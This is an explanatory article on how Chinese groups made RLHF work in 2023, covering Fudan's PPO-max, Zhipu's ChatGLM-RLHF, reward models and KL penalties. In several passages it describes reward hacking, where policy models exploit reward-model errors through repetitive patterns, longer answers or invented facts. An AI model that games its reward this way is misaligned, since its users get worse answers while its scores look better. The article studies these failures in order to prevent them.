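# Chinese research on making reinforcement learning from human feedback work

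## How RLHF worked in early 2023 and why it was hard to run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text from the internet, which is a different skill from answering a question well. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In RLHF, researchers collect many such comparisons, fit a scoring model to them, and then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. They first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

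Anyone who wanted to copy the method in early 2023 worked mainly from two papers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI had built InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version. The two papers gave the formulas and most of the settings, so the Chinese groups that took up RLHF in 2023 could start from a published pipeline, but they still had to get it to run.

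### From example answers to a reward model

The InstructGPT pipeline has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using roughly 13,000 prompts. The result is called the SFT model. In place of this stage, Anthropic used "context distillation", which trains a model to behave as if a long prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct came before every user question. Bai and colleagues considered this much closer to simple prompting than to training on demonstrations.

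The second stage produces the reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single number in place of the next word. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Every ranking breaks down into preference pairs (nine ranked answers make 36 of them), and the reward model learns from each pair by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

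where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $r$ the score. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Behind it lies the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, place it in a family of models that researchers first applied to perception and to how people choose between means of transport.

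Suppose one answer scores 1.5 and another 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since only the gap has meaning. The next stage nevertheless maximises the raw score. Bai and colleagues admitted that there was no good reason for this and that they were following earlier work.

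The labels are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose labels were not in the training data. The later stages of training use this imperfect predictor to judge which answers are good.

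### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the third stage a copy of the SFT model becomes the policy model, the one that training changes. It receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets a score from the reward model. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes the tokens of well-scored answers more likely and those of badly scored answers less likely. (A token is the unit in which the model writes, a word or a piece of one.)

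Left alone, the policy model would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to score highly, including text unlike anything in the comparison data, where the scores mean little. The standard guard is a deduction called the KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the policy model, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. If the logarithm of the ratio is 4 for the answer that scored 1.5, the policy model is now about 55 times as likely to write that answer as the SFT model was. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.2 and the reward falls to 1.3.

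How much this penalty mattered was already unsettled in 2022. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, while Anthropic used 0.001. Bai and colleagues suspected that a penalty this small did very little and might be unnecessary.

PPO has a restraint of its own, which works on a shorter timescale. The algorithm collects a batch of answers and then takes several optimisation steps on that same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this without a limit often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy was to maximise, for each token,

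$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the token's probability under the model being updated with its probability under the model that wrote the batch. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the token turned out than expected. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggested and that both OpenAI and Anthropic adopted, a ratio of 1.4 and an advantage of 1 give a clipped value of 1.2. Raising the token's probability further would not increase the objective, so training stops pushing it up. Taking the minimum deliberately makes the rule asymmetric. If the same token had an advantage of −1, the objective would keep the full −1.4, and training would keep pushing the probability back down.

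On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1, the unclipped version averaged −0.39 and the clipped version 0.82. This is strong evidence for clipping, though it comes from small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Clipping doesn't prevent slow drift, because it limits change only relative to the start of the current batch. Many small permitted steps can move a model far from where it started, and in RLHF only the KL penalty measures that total distance.

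### Judging single tokens

The advantage is the awkward quantity in all this. The reward model scores a finished answer, so three hundred tokens may share one number, and PPO needs to know which of them deserved it. For this it trains a value model, which predicts at each point in the answer how much reward is still to come. (Most papers call it the critic.)

Generalized advantage estimation turns those predictions into advantages. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) developed it for simulated walking robots in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Say the value model predicted 0.8 before a token and 1.1 after it, the token itself earned no reward, and the rest of the answer eventually earned 1.3. One estimate of the token's advantage is the change in the prediction, 0.3. This estimate is steady, but any error in the value model goes straight into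 it. Another is the reward that actually arrived minus the first prediction, 0.5. This estimate does not depend on the value model being accurate, but it is noisy because it credits the token with the luck of all the tokens that followed. Generalized advantage estimation takes a weighted average of these two and every estimate in between, and a setting called $\lambda$ moves the weight from the first (at 0) to the second (at 1). How well a value model can make these predictions for text, and whether they are needed, became one of the main disputes in the Chinese literature.

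### Four models in memory

PPO needs a policy model, a value model, a reward model and a reference model. The policy and value models change throughout training and the other two stay frozen, but all four have to be available for every batch. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that a simpler algorithm needs only the policy, reward and reference models, and that PPO adds the learned value model, which is often as large as the others.

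Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, put the memory requirement at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning. For Llama 7B, a small model even then, they estimated about 220 gigabytes, while the large graphics processors of the day held 80. The Microsoft researchers scaled this estimate up from cheaper runs because the cost of full PPO training had led them to leave it out of their experiments. OpenAI had also economised by training all its policy models, including the largest at 175 billion parameters, with a reward model and a value model of 6 billion parameters each. Larger reward models were less stable in training, which made them poor starting points for the value model.

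RLHF was also slow, because the policy model has to write fresh answers throughout training, one token at a time. According to *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), writing these answers accounted for about a fifth of the computation but could take up a large share of the running time, and existing systems often reached less than 5% of what the hardware could do. The DeepSpeed-Chat software, which Microsoft built to run the whole pipeline, cut the cost sharply. Its developers reported finishing the PPO stage for a 13-billion-parameter model in nine hours on eight processors, for about 290 dollars. Their example runs used a reward model of only 350 million parameters, so this is a favourable case. Still, by August 2023 a university laboratory could afford to try PPO, although getting a good model out of it remained difficult.

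### Why outsiders found it unstable

Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to text generation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes each token as an action chosen from a vocabulary, which for Llama has 32,000 entries, so the space to search is enormous. The feedback is sparse and comes from a learned model that can be wrong. The models also depend on each other. A poor value model gives poor advantage estimates, which push the policy model toward odd answers unlike any the value model or reward model was trained on.

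Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had stopped several runs early because they became unstable, and had found smaller models harder to keep stable. They thought the smaller models were harder probably because the comparisons came from a 52-billion-parameter model, so a small model's answers were unlike those the reward model had been trained on. Most outsiders worked with small models like these.

In July 2023, the natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described why RLHF was hard to run. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) explained that four models had to work together, rewards were sparse, exploration was inefficient, and training was very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher picks before training starts. Researchers discover a wrong setting only after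 an expensive run has failed. They believed the cost of this trial and error kept researchers from attempting RLHF at all.

Completed runs could also give disappointing results. Santacroce and colleagues compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Llama 7B, training only small add-on weights to save computing resources and using GPT-4 as the judge. Averaged over four datasets, PPO's expected win rate against the other methods in the study was 50.7%, compared with 48.6% for the SFT model. PPO had a larger lead on summaries, 55.5% to 46.0%, but trailed on questions from the StackExchange websites, 49.4% to 51.7%, where the trained models often started repeating their answers.

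The StackExchange result is a case of reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers do not improve. Its gradual form is overoptimization, in which training against a reward model helps at first but does harm past some point. Bai and colleagues looked for signs of this by splitting their comparison data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy model against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the scores from the reward model used in training were higher, which suggests that the policy model was by then learning that reward model's particular errors. They acknowledged that this test is indirect, because both reward models might share a mistake.

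### Ways around PPO

The simplest of the known alternatives to reinforcement learning was best-of-n, which samples $n$ answers, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. However, each reply takes $n$ times as much computation to produce. Bai and colleagues, who call the method rejection sampling, estimated very roughly that their best PPO-trained models did at least as well as best-of-64.

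Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in May 2023, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. The ideal policy under the KL-penalised reward has a known form, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Rearranging this formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the pairwise loss can train the policy directly on preference pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

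Some tasks do not need a model of human preference. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run the tests for a piece of code, and the result is a verifiable reward. In early 2023, verifiable rewards were a side issue for people building chat assistants. They later became central to training models that reason at length, and Lambert notes that many projects training such models switch off the KL penalty.

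### The Chinese groups and what divides them

"Chinese research" here means work from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, including papers written jointly with institutions elsewhere, regardless of the authors' nationality. The Fudan and ByteDance paper is typical in pairing a university with a company. Tsinghua University likewise worked with Zhipu AI, which develops the ChatGLM assistant. Shanghai AI Laboratory built the InternLM models, and a group at Peking University concentrated on safety. Researchers at Alibaba and at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology proposed early substitutes for PPO. DeepSeek, which later became the best known of these institutions abroad, came to RLHF through its work on mathematics.

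Chinese research groups started from the same published pipeline and ran into many of the same failures, but they disagreed about which part was at fault. The Fudan group kept all four models and constrained the policy model more tightly, in a version of the algorithm called PPO-max. DeepSeek kept reinforcement learning but dropped the value model, replacing its estimate with the average score of several answers to the same prompt (group relative policy optimization, or GRPO). The Alibaba and Hong Kong researchers thought ranking or selecting sampled answers would be enough without PPO. Others focused on the preference labels and reward scores, because if the labels are wrong, or a single score captures too little about an answer, a more stable optimiser only reaches the wrong target more reliably.

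## Fudan's case for stabilising PPO by limiting policy change

Zheng and colleagues kept using PPO and studied why it failed. Researchers working on games and simulated robots had made many small adjustments to the algorithm, and much of PPO's measured success seemed to come from them, but nobody knew which ones would also work for language models. The Fudan and ByteDance group tried them one by one and concluded that a successful run depends mainly on limiting how far the policy model can change.

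Their trial runs started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, which they had fine-tuned on a million examples of instructions and answers. Professional annotators compared about 39,000 pairs of Chinese answers to provide data for the reward model. PPO then used 8,000 queries on harmlessness and 20,000 on helpfulness. A parallel English version used Llama 7B and about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's public data. Most of the trial runs used only a random subset of the Chinese data, and the researchers stopped them once they could see how the methods differed. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of each method's stability than of how good a model it could eventually produce.

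### What a collapsing run looks like

Under ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged, but when people and GPT-4 judged the output, higher rewards did not mean better answers. The policy model had settled into a few fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, a failure that Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse.

Other measurements did change when this happened. Answers became uniformly longer, the KL divergence (the average of the log ratio in the KL penalty) changed sharply, and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of the next token are. A value of 8 means about as much uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A very low value means the next token is almost certain, as it would be when the model repeats a stock phrase.

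The group therefore advises practitioners to rely more on perplexity, KL divergence and answer length than on reward and loss. PPO pushes the reward up in both good and bad runs, so a rising reward only confirms that the optimiser is working. The other three measures describe the model's text, and a sudden change in them suggests that the answers no longer resemble those the reward model learned to judge. The spread of rewards on validation prompts was a similar warning sign, as it kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail of extreme scores after the collapse.

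These measurements can help detect failing training, but they are poor at ranking two models that are both training well. In Bai and colleagues' runs, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, which would let a researcher predict how far a model must move to reach a given reward. Zheng and colleagues found this relation weak in smaller models like theirs. Changes in answer length are also hard to interpret. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B with PPO on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, yet simulated judges still preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time.

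The standard test of a reward model, its accuracy on validation pairs, also proved unreliable. Accuracy had almost stopped improving after 200 of 1,000 training steps, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results. Two reward models can apparently agree with people equally often but differ in how well they guide training. Zheng and colleagues gave no numbers for these PPO runs. They also used the reward model's weights to initialise the value model, so the early version may have harmed training in either role.

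### Which changes kept training stable

Several of the adjustments rescale the numbers that PPO works with. Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running total of past rewards. Earlier work outside language modelling had found it useful, but in Fudan's experiments training went the same way with or without it.

Reward normalisation with clipping did more. It replaces the score $r$ with

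$$\tilde{r} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar{r}}{s},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of past rewards. Suppose the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1.5 and $\delta$ is 0.3. An answer that scores 3 normalises to 0.67 and one that scores 8 normalises to 4, but both come out as 0.3. The policy model gains nothing by finding freakish answers with extreme scores.

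This steadied training for a while, but with $\delta$ at 0.3 the warning metrics still rose slowly, which Zheng and colleagues took as a sign that collapse would come later. Looser limits let the reward climb higher, but human judges did not see a matching improvement. The group could not tell from the reward which limit was best, and human evaluation is slow. They therefore recommend a loose limit combined with other restraints.

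Clipping the advantages had much the same effect but was harder to tune. The researchers advise against combining these adjustments, because changes to the advantages and to the value model's loss worked against each other.

All the restraints on the policy model could make training converge, but only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus kept it stable for long. The group applied the KL penalty to each token. In a sample answer from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of RLHF on summarisation, the final token receives a score of 4.5 and the others only their penalties. In Fudan's runs, a penalty weight of 0.05 corrected the drift that had appeared late in earlier runs and allowed longer training. Lower weights gave higher rewards but more drift. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that answers could improve a good deal while the KL divergence stayed close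 to zero, so a model does not have to change much before people prefer it.

The entropy bonus rewards the policy model for spreading its probability over more tokens, which directly counteracts the loss of variety in a collapse. It needs no reference model, but a 10% change in one threshold was enough to make training fail. When it did work, it had no clear advantage over the KL penalty, and the group recommends the penalty.

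PPO's own clipping rule, which acts only within a batch, did not provide the lasting stability of the KL penalty at any of the clipping values tested, and changing the value made little difference. The researchers also tried computing PPO's probability ratio against the fixed reference model instead of the model that generated the batch, which ties every update to the starting point. Combined with the KL penalty, this made training even more stable, but the final model was worse.

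The starting conditions also mattered. Early in training, the value model has not yet learned to predict rewards, and the policy model moves in inconsistent directions. Zheng and colleagues improved stability by training the value model alone until its prediction error approached zero, and only then updating the policy model. Initialising the value model from the reward model or from the SFT model eventually gave similar results. Skipping supervised fine-tuning failed because a policy model that went straight from pre-training to PPO lost much of its language ability.

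### PPO-max and its results

PPO-max is the combination the group chose after these tests. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model and trains alone before PPO begins. During PPO, the algorithm normalises and clips the rewards using their past mean and variance, then subtracts the KL penalty. It keeps only a small store of sampled answers, so the policy model learns from recent ones. At each update it clips the value model's loss and caps the overall size of the gradient. The gradient cap had made no visible difference in the tests, but the group kept it because most PPO software uses it. The algorithm also mixes in next-token training on pre-training text, as InstructGPT did, to preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

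Most of these parts came from earlier papers. The group's contribution was to compare them on a language model and choose a combination whose parts did not interfere with one another. The resulting algorithm ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing.

Annotators then compared the PPO-max models with the SFT models. On English prompts about harmlessness, they preferred the PPO-max answer 62% of the time and the SFT answer 5%. On helpfulness, they preferred PPO-max 44% to 30%. The Chinese model also improved on both. GPT-4's judgments were similar, but with more ties on harmlessness and a larger gain on helpfulness.

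The group also compared its models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, using GPT-4 as the judge. The English model lost 45% of comparisons before PPO-max and 24% after it, while the Chinese model's losses fell from 37% to 29%. Zheng and colleagues describe this in their introduction as alignment performance comparable to ChatGPT's. That is generous, since they later acknowledge that their models still lagged behind.

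A more serious gap is that the final comparisons use SFT models and ChatGPT as baselines, but no model trained with ordinary PPO. The results are good evidence that RLHF can improve a 7-billion-parameter model, particularly in refusing harmful requests, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the added restraints. An ordinary PPO run might have done as well if stopped before the collapse, when Zheng and colleagues themselves expected the best results to appear.

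PPO training also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Adding pre-training text reversed part of the drop. (The group lists this text as part of PPO-max but here compares "PPO-max" with a version that includes it, so the PPO-max model in this test was presumably trained without it.) Alibaba's researchers reported in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) that this requires far more pre-training data than PPO data. They also found that giving the pre-training text too much weight interfered with learning from the reward model, while giving it too little hardly helped.

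Zheng and colleagues acknowledged several limits. They had studied mainly one model size. Their Chinese preference dataset was small, and they doubted they had enough data to evaluate the reward model thoroughly. They relied on human and GPT-4 comparisons and made little use of standard benchmarks. In the PPO stage they prioritised stability over final quality, and they warned that stable training does not guarantee a good final model.

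They released their work in July 2023 as *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), with PPO code, Chinese and English reward models, and the English SFT and policy models. They held back the Chinese SFT model, so outsiders could not exactly repeat the Chinese experiments behind most of the recommendations, though they could run the English pipeline. A version of the paper, Zheng, Dou and colleagues' *Delve into PPO* (2023), won the best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop on instruction tuning.

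Two months after the release, Alibaba described a similar recipe for its Qwen models. It trained the value model alone for 50 steps, normalised rewards by their running mean, set the KL weight to 0.04, clipped the value model's loss and mixed in pre-training text. This suggests that the combination was practical for a company training its own assistant, though Alibaba may not have taken it from Fudan, because several of its parts were already public.

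### How much the KL penalty explains

Experiments give mixed support to the idea that the KL penalty keeps RLHF stable, though this has since become the standard explanation, as in Srivastava and Aggarwal's *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

Zheng and colleagues found a KL penalty weight of 0.05 critical, and contrasted this with Anthropic's doubts about its own weight of 0.001. The two findings are compatible. Bai and colleagues based Anthropic's doubts on the size of the penalty. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below 0.1, and on their reward scale a gap of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to only about 52.5%. At a weight of 0.05, a divergence of 100 would give a penalty of 5, which corresponds to a preference of more than 99%. PPO-max also normalises and clips its rewards, so the two weights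 are not directly comparable.

OpenAI had already published a better test, in which Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight for InstructGPT and asked people to rate the answers. Ratings were poor with no penalty and with a weight of 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. So Chinese researchers did not discover the penalty's importance, but Fudan's experiments compared it with the alternatives and showed what happens during training without it.

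The main evidence against Fudan's view also came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers used a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement to track the true score throughout training. When they varied the KL penalty, the true score depended only on how far the policy model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the model settle closer to that point, much as stopping the run early would have done. The researchers warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also thought that PPO's built-in limit on each update held back overoptimization better than an explicit KL penalty did. They could not explain why, and Fudan's comparison of clipping values suggests the opposite.

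If the KL penalty only imitates early stopping, PPO-max saves people from guessing when to stop but would not produce better assistants. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty does more. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes against learned reward models, using a relative of GRPO instead of PPO, and applied early stopping to every method. The KL penalty still raised the win rate against reference answers, from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. A different restraint, which penalises steep gradients and ignores distance from the starting model, did better at all three sizes. These results support Fudan's general case for restraint more than its choice of the KL penalty.

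The right limit on policy change is hard to set. When Singhal and colleagues raised their KL weight from 0.04 to 0.12, simulated judges preferred the new answers to those of standard PPO only 43% to 45% of the time, depending on the dataset. They also tested reward normalisation, citing the Fudan paper. On WebGPT it cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss of quality, but on a dialogue dataset its win rate against standard PPO was only 41%. These results fit Zheng and colleagues' earlier warning that settings that stabilise training can produce a worse model.

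How much the penalty helps also depends on where the reward comes from. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. When a rule checked the answers, accuracy was 72.9% without a KL penalty and 72.4% with one. When a small language model graded them instead, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. A limit on policy change helps most when the policy model can get high scores for bad answers, as it can in RLHF with a learned reward model.

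Even when a KL penalty helps, it does not correct a faulty reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. In Zheng and colleagues' own test data, one answer to a question about the gymnast Zou Kai gave the facts correctly, while a longer one invented a birthplace and a career for him. Their reward model scored the invented answer much higher. A KL penalty can slow the policy model's drift towards such answers, but it does not lower their scores.

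## Zhipu and Tsinghua's account of running RLHF for ChatGLM

Fudan had concentrated on PPO, but researchers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University also worked on the flaws in the reward model while preparing models for the free ChatGLM service. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the service opened in March 2023, when its developers were still examining how to apply RLHF. They found that supervised fine-tuning achieved most of the alignment with human preferences. RLHF helped with the remaining problems, including refusals, unsafe answers, answers that mixed Chinese with English, and conversations that became incoherent.

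Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, described their RLHF pipeline and the problems they encountered. They trained models of 6 and 32 billion parameters, while most published work at the time used small models or trained only add-on weights. PPO on the larger model took two to three days on 8 to 16 servers, each with eight A100 processors.

### Comparisons and the reward model

The team sorted prompts by type of request so that each type had enough examples. A classifier then checked whether each prompt had a clear purpose, made sense and could be answered. For instance, it rejected a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number. Annotators chose the better of two answers to a prompt overall, considering helpfulness and safety.

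The researchers then removed ties and cycles. In a cycle, annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model can't learn a consistent ranking from these judgements because no set of scores satisfies all three. The training set contained 221,866 comparisons, more than five times as many as Fudan's Chinese dataset.

Annotators also tend to prefer long, well-structured answers, and a reward model can learn to score length instead of content. Hou and colleagues grouped the preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won half the time. If the longer answer wins 700 of the 1,000 pairs in a group, for example, keeping 300 pairs of each kind removes the link between length and winning. Balancing only the dataset as a whole would be weaker, because longer answers could still win most pairs with a large difference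 in length and lose most pairs with a small one.

Hou and colleagues did not compare this reward model with one trained on unbalanced pairs. Singhal and colleagues had tested almost the same method six months earlier, with buckets 10 tokens wide. On StackExchange questions, it reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to −0.09, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. PPO with the balanced reward model still beat standard PPO in 57% of simulated comparisons on those questions, and its answers were much shorter. On a dialogue dataset, the correlation hardly changed and the win rate was only 44%.

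The scores also swung widely while the reward model was training. Since only the gap between two scores affects the pairwise loss, both can drift up or down together at no cost. Hou and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the squared scores:

$$r(x,y_w)^2 + r(x,y_l)^2$$

Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 now incur a penalty of 242.5, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which are just as far apart, incur only 0.5. The penalty keeps scores near zero, but it also pulls the two scores towards each other, which makes the reward model less confident.

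On an internal test set, the 32-billion-parameter reward model matched human preferences 65% of the time and the smaller one 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Hou and colleagues compared this with the roughly 64% that Meta reported for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model, which Meta measured on different pairs. Their larger model reached only 68% on its training data, so overfitting explains few of its errors. Noisy labels or distinctions the model could not make probably explain more.

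### Measuring each answer against a reference

The pairwise loss teaches a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt, but PPO trains on many prompts at once. Hou and colleagues found that typical scores differed greatly between tasks, and even between prompts within a task, so a high score did not reliably mean a good answer. They generated one reference answer to each prompt before training and subtracted its score:

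$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a poem scores 3.4 and its reference 3.0, while a solution to a mathematics problem scores 0.2 and its reference −1.0. The poem's raw score is much higher. Subtracting the reference scores leaves 0.4 for the poem and 1.2 for the solution, and a KL penalty of 0.2 on each reduces these to 0.2 and 1.0. The solution now gets the larger reward because it improved more on its reference.

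PPO-max's normalisation cannot make this correction because it subtracts the same running mean for every prompt. Hou and colleagues did not normalise rewards or advantages, and reported that the reference rewards kept training stable. They acknowledged a similar idea in earlier work on pairwise PPO.

Subtracting the same number from the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change which answer is best. A good value model could achieve much the same effect as this subtraction by learning that poems usually score about 3 and predicting that score for the next one. With the reference reward, the value model does not have to learn this, which matters most early in training, when its predictions are poor. But the reference reward is noisy because it comes from a single answer. If that answer happens to be bad, almost any new answer to the prompt looks like an improvement until the value model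 learns to predict the higher scores.

The reference reward is the only fix that the researchers tested by leaving it out. They plotted the reward and estimated KL divergence of the 32-billion-parameter model with and without it, and described the rise in reward as similar in both runs. They then write that KL divergence rose much less without the reference reward, "as expected", which is surprising because the fix was meant to stabilise training. If that statement is right, the fix brought no extra reward and let the model drift further from the SFT model. If they swapped the labels, the fix achieved a similar reward with less drift, which would support their argument better.

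The paper also reports that the reward starts near zero when a baseline reward is subtracted, and mentions a steadier training loss. The near-zero start is weak evidence, since a policy model that still writes like the reference answers will score about the same as they do. The experiment therefore gives little support to the paper's claim that the subtraction substantially improves stability.

Zhipu kept a separate baseline for each prompt. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on one of the company's later models, describes subtracting the average reward of a group of responses, as GRPO does. This average is less affected by one bad reference response.

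Before PPO, Hou and colleagues also had the model write several answers to each prompt, and they removed prompts whose answers received scores that varied too little. When all the answers to a prompt earn about the same reward, none is much better than expected, so training has little to reinforce. *GLM-4.5* gives the same reason for matching problem difficulty to the model's ability, since a batch in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong provides no useful signal.

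However, a learned reward model may score a correct proof and a faulty one alike because it cannot tell them apart. The filter would then discard a prompt from which the policy model could still learn a lot.

### Skills lost during RLHF

After RLHF, the policy model lost some of the behaviour it had learned in supervised fine-tuning. When users asked who it was, it called itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM. It also produced invalid JSON, a structured text format that programs use to exchange data. Programs usually cannot read JSON if a bracket is missing.

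Hou and colleagues suspected that the prompts used in RLHF differed too much from the SFT data, or that the reward model missed such small details. The KL penalty had not prevented the problem. It measures change only on the prompts that PPO uses, and probably few of those asked for the model's name or for JSON.

To solve this, they added a supervised loss to each training step. Alongside the RLHF prompts, the policy model trained on a small number of human-annotated answers for particular tasks, which raised the probability of each annotated answer. This loss protects specific behaviours, whereas InstructGPT and PPO-max mixed in pre-training text to preserve general abilities. It depends on the developers noticing which behaviours the model has lost and supplying examples of them. The researchers published no counts of invalid JSON before and after the change, so the only evidence of its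 benefit is their own account.

Later GLM models still had both kinds of problem. *GLM-4.5* describes a final round of training to reduce language mixing, repetition and formatting mistakes. These faults often appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so training on ordinary prompts rarely penalised them. The developers therefore collected prompts likely to trigger them.

*GLM-5* (2026) reports that training for one goal after another could make the model lose earlier skills. Its developers added a last stage in which saved models from earlier stages act as teachers. The advantage of each token is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability for that token and the current model's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the advantage is about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. This extends the protection against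 losing skills from a small set of annotated answers to the prompts of whole training stages.

### Fitting PPO onto many processors

Generating answers took more than 80% of PPO's training time. Large training runs usually divide the work among processors in three ways. Data parallelism gives each group of processors different examples, tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a layer, and pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different processors.

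Pipelines work well for processing large batches of finished text. But when a model generates an answer, each token must pass through every layer before the model can start on the next one, and a long answer needs a thousand or more such passes. Processors in a pipeline are idle for much of that time, so Hou and colleagues used only data and tensor parallelism for PPO.

They kept all three for DPO, which trains on answers written beforehand. Unlike the Stanford team that introduced DPO, they trained a reward model and used it to choose pairs of answers with different scores. This let them build new training pairs without asking annotators to label each one.

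### What people and GPT-4 preferred

For the main test, annotators compared the 32-billion-parameter PPO model with its SFT model on 400 Chinese prompts, 50 from each of eight subjects. Two people judged each prompt, under rules that were deliberately lenient about ties. PPO won 30% of the comparisons, lost 15% and tied 55%. The difference, about 120 wins to 60 losses, is too large to be explained by chance.

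The gain varied by subject. PPO won 40% to 8% in creative writing and 42% to 16% in role-play. In mathematics it won 16% to 14%, a difference equivalent to one prompt in 50. In programming it won 22% to 6%, a larger gain than the researchers had expected, but most of those prompts were requests for practical guidance, such as how to install software on Linux. In the team's experience, the reward model still had difficulty finding errors in code.

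This evidence comes from an internal test set, and outsiders cannot check whether its prompts resemble what users ask. Although Zhipu ran a public service, the paper does not compare how its users responded to the two models.

The public test was AlignBench, which Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) built from 683 Chinese questions. Many of its developers also worked at Tsinghua and Zhipu, and several co-wrote the ChatGLM-RLHF paper. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues found that these scores agreed with human ratings on which of two answers was better about 75% of the time, excluding ties.

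| Model | AlignBench score | Average answer (tokens) | Change in length from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, SFT | 4.58 | 255.3 | |
| 6B, DPO | 4.80 | 427.5 | +67.5% |
| 6B, PPO | 4.90 | 237.4 | −7.0% |
| 32B, SFT | 6.37 | 305.6 | |
| 32B, DPO | 6.68 | 410.9 | +34.5% |
| 32B, PPO | 6.75 | 379.6 | +24.2% |

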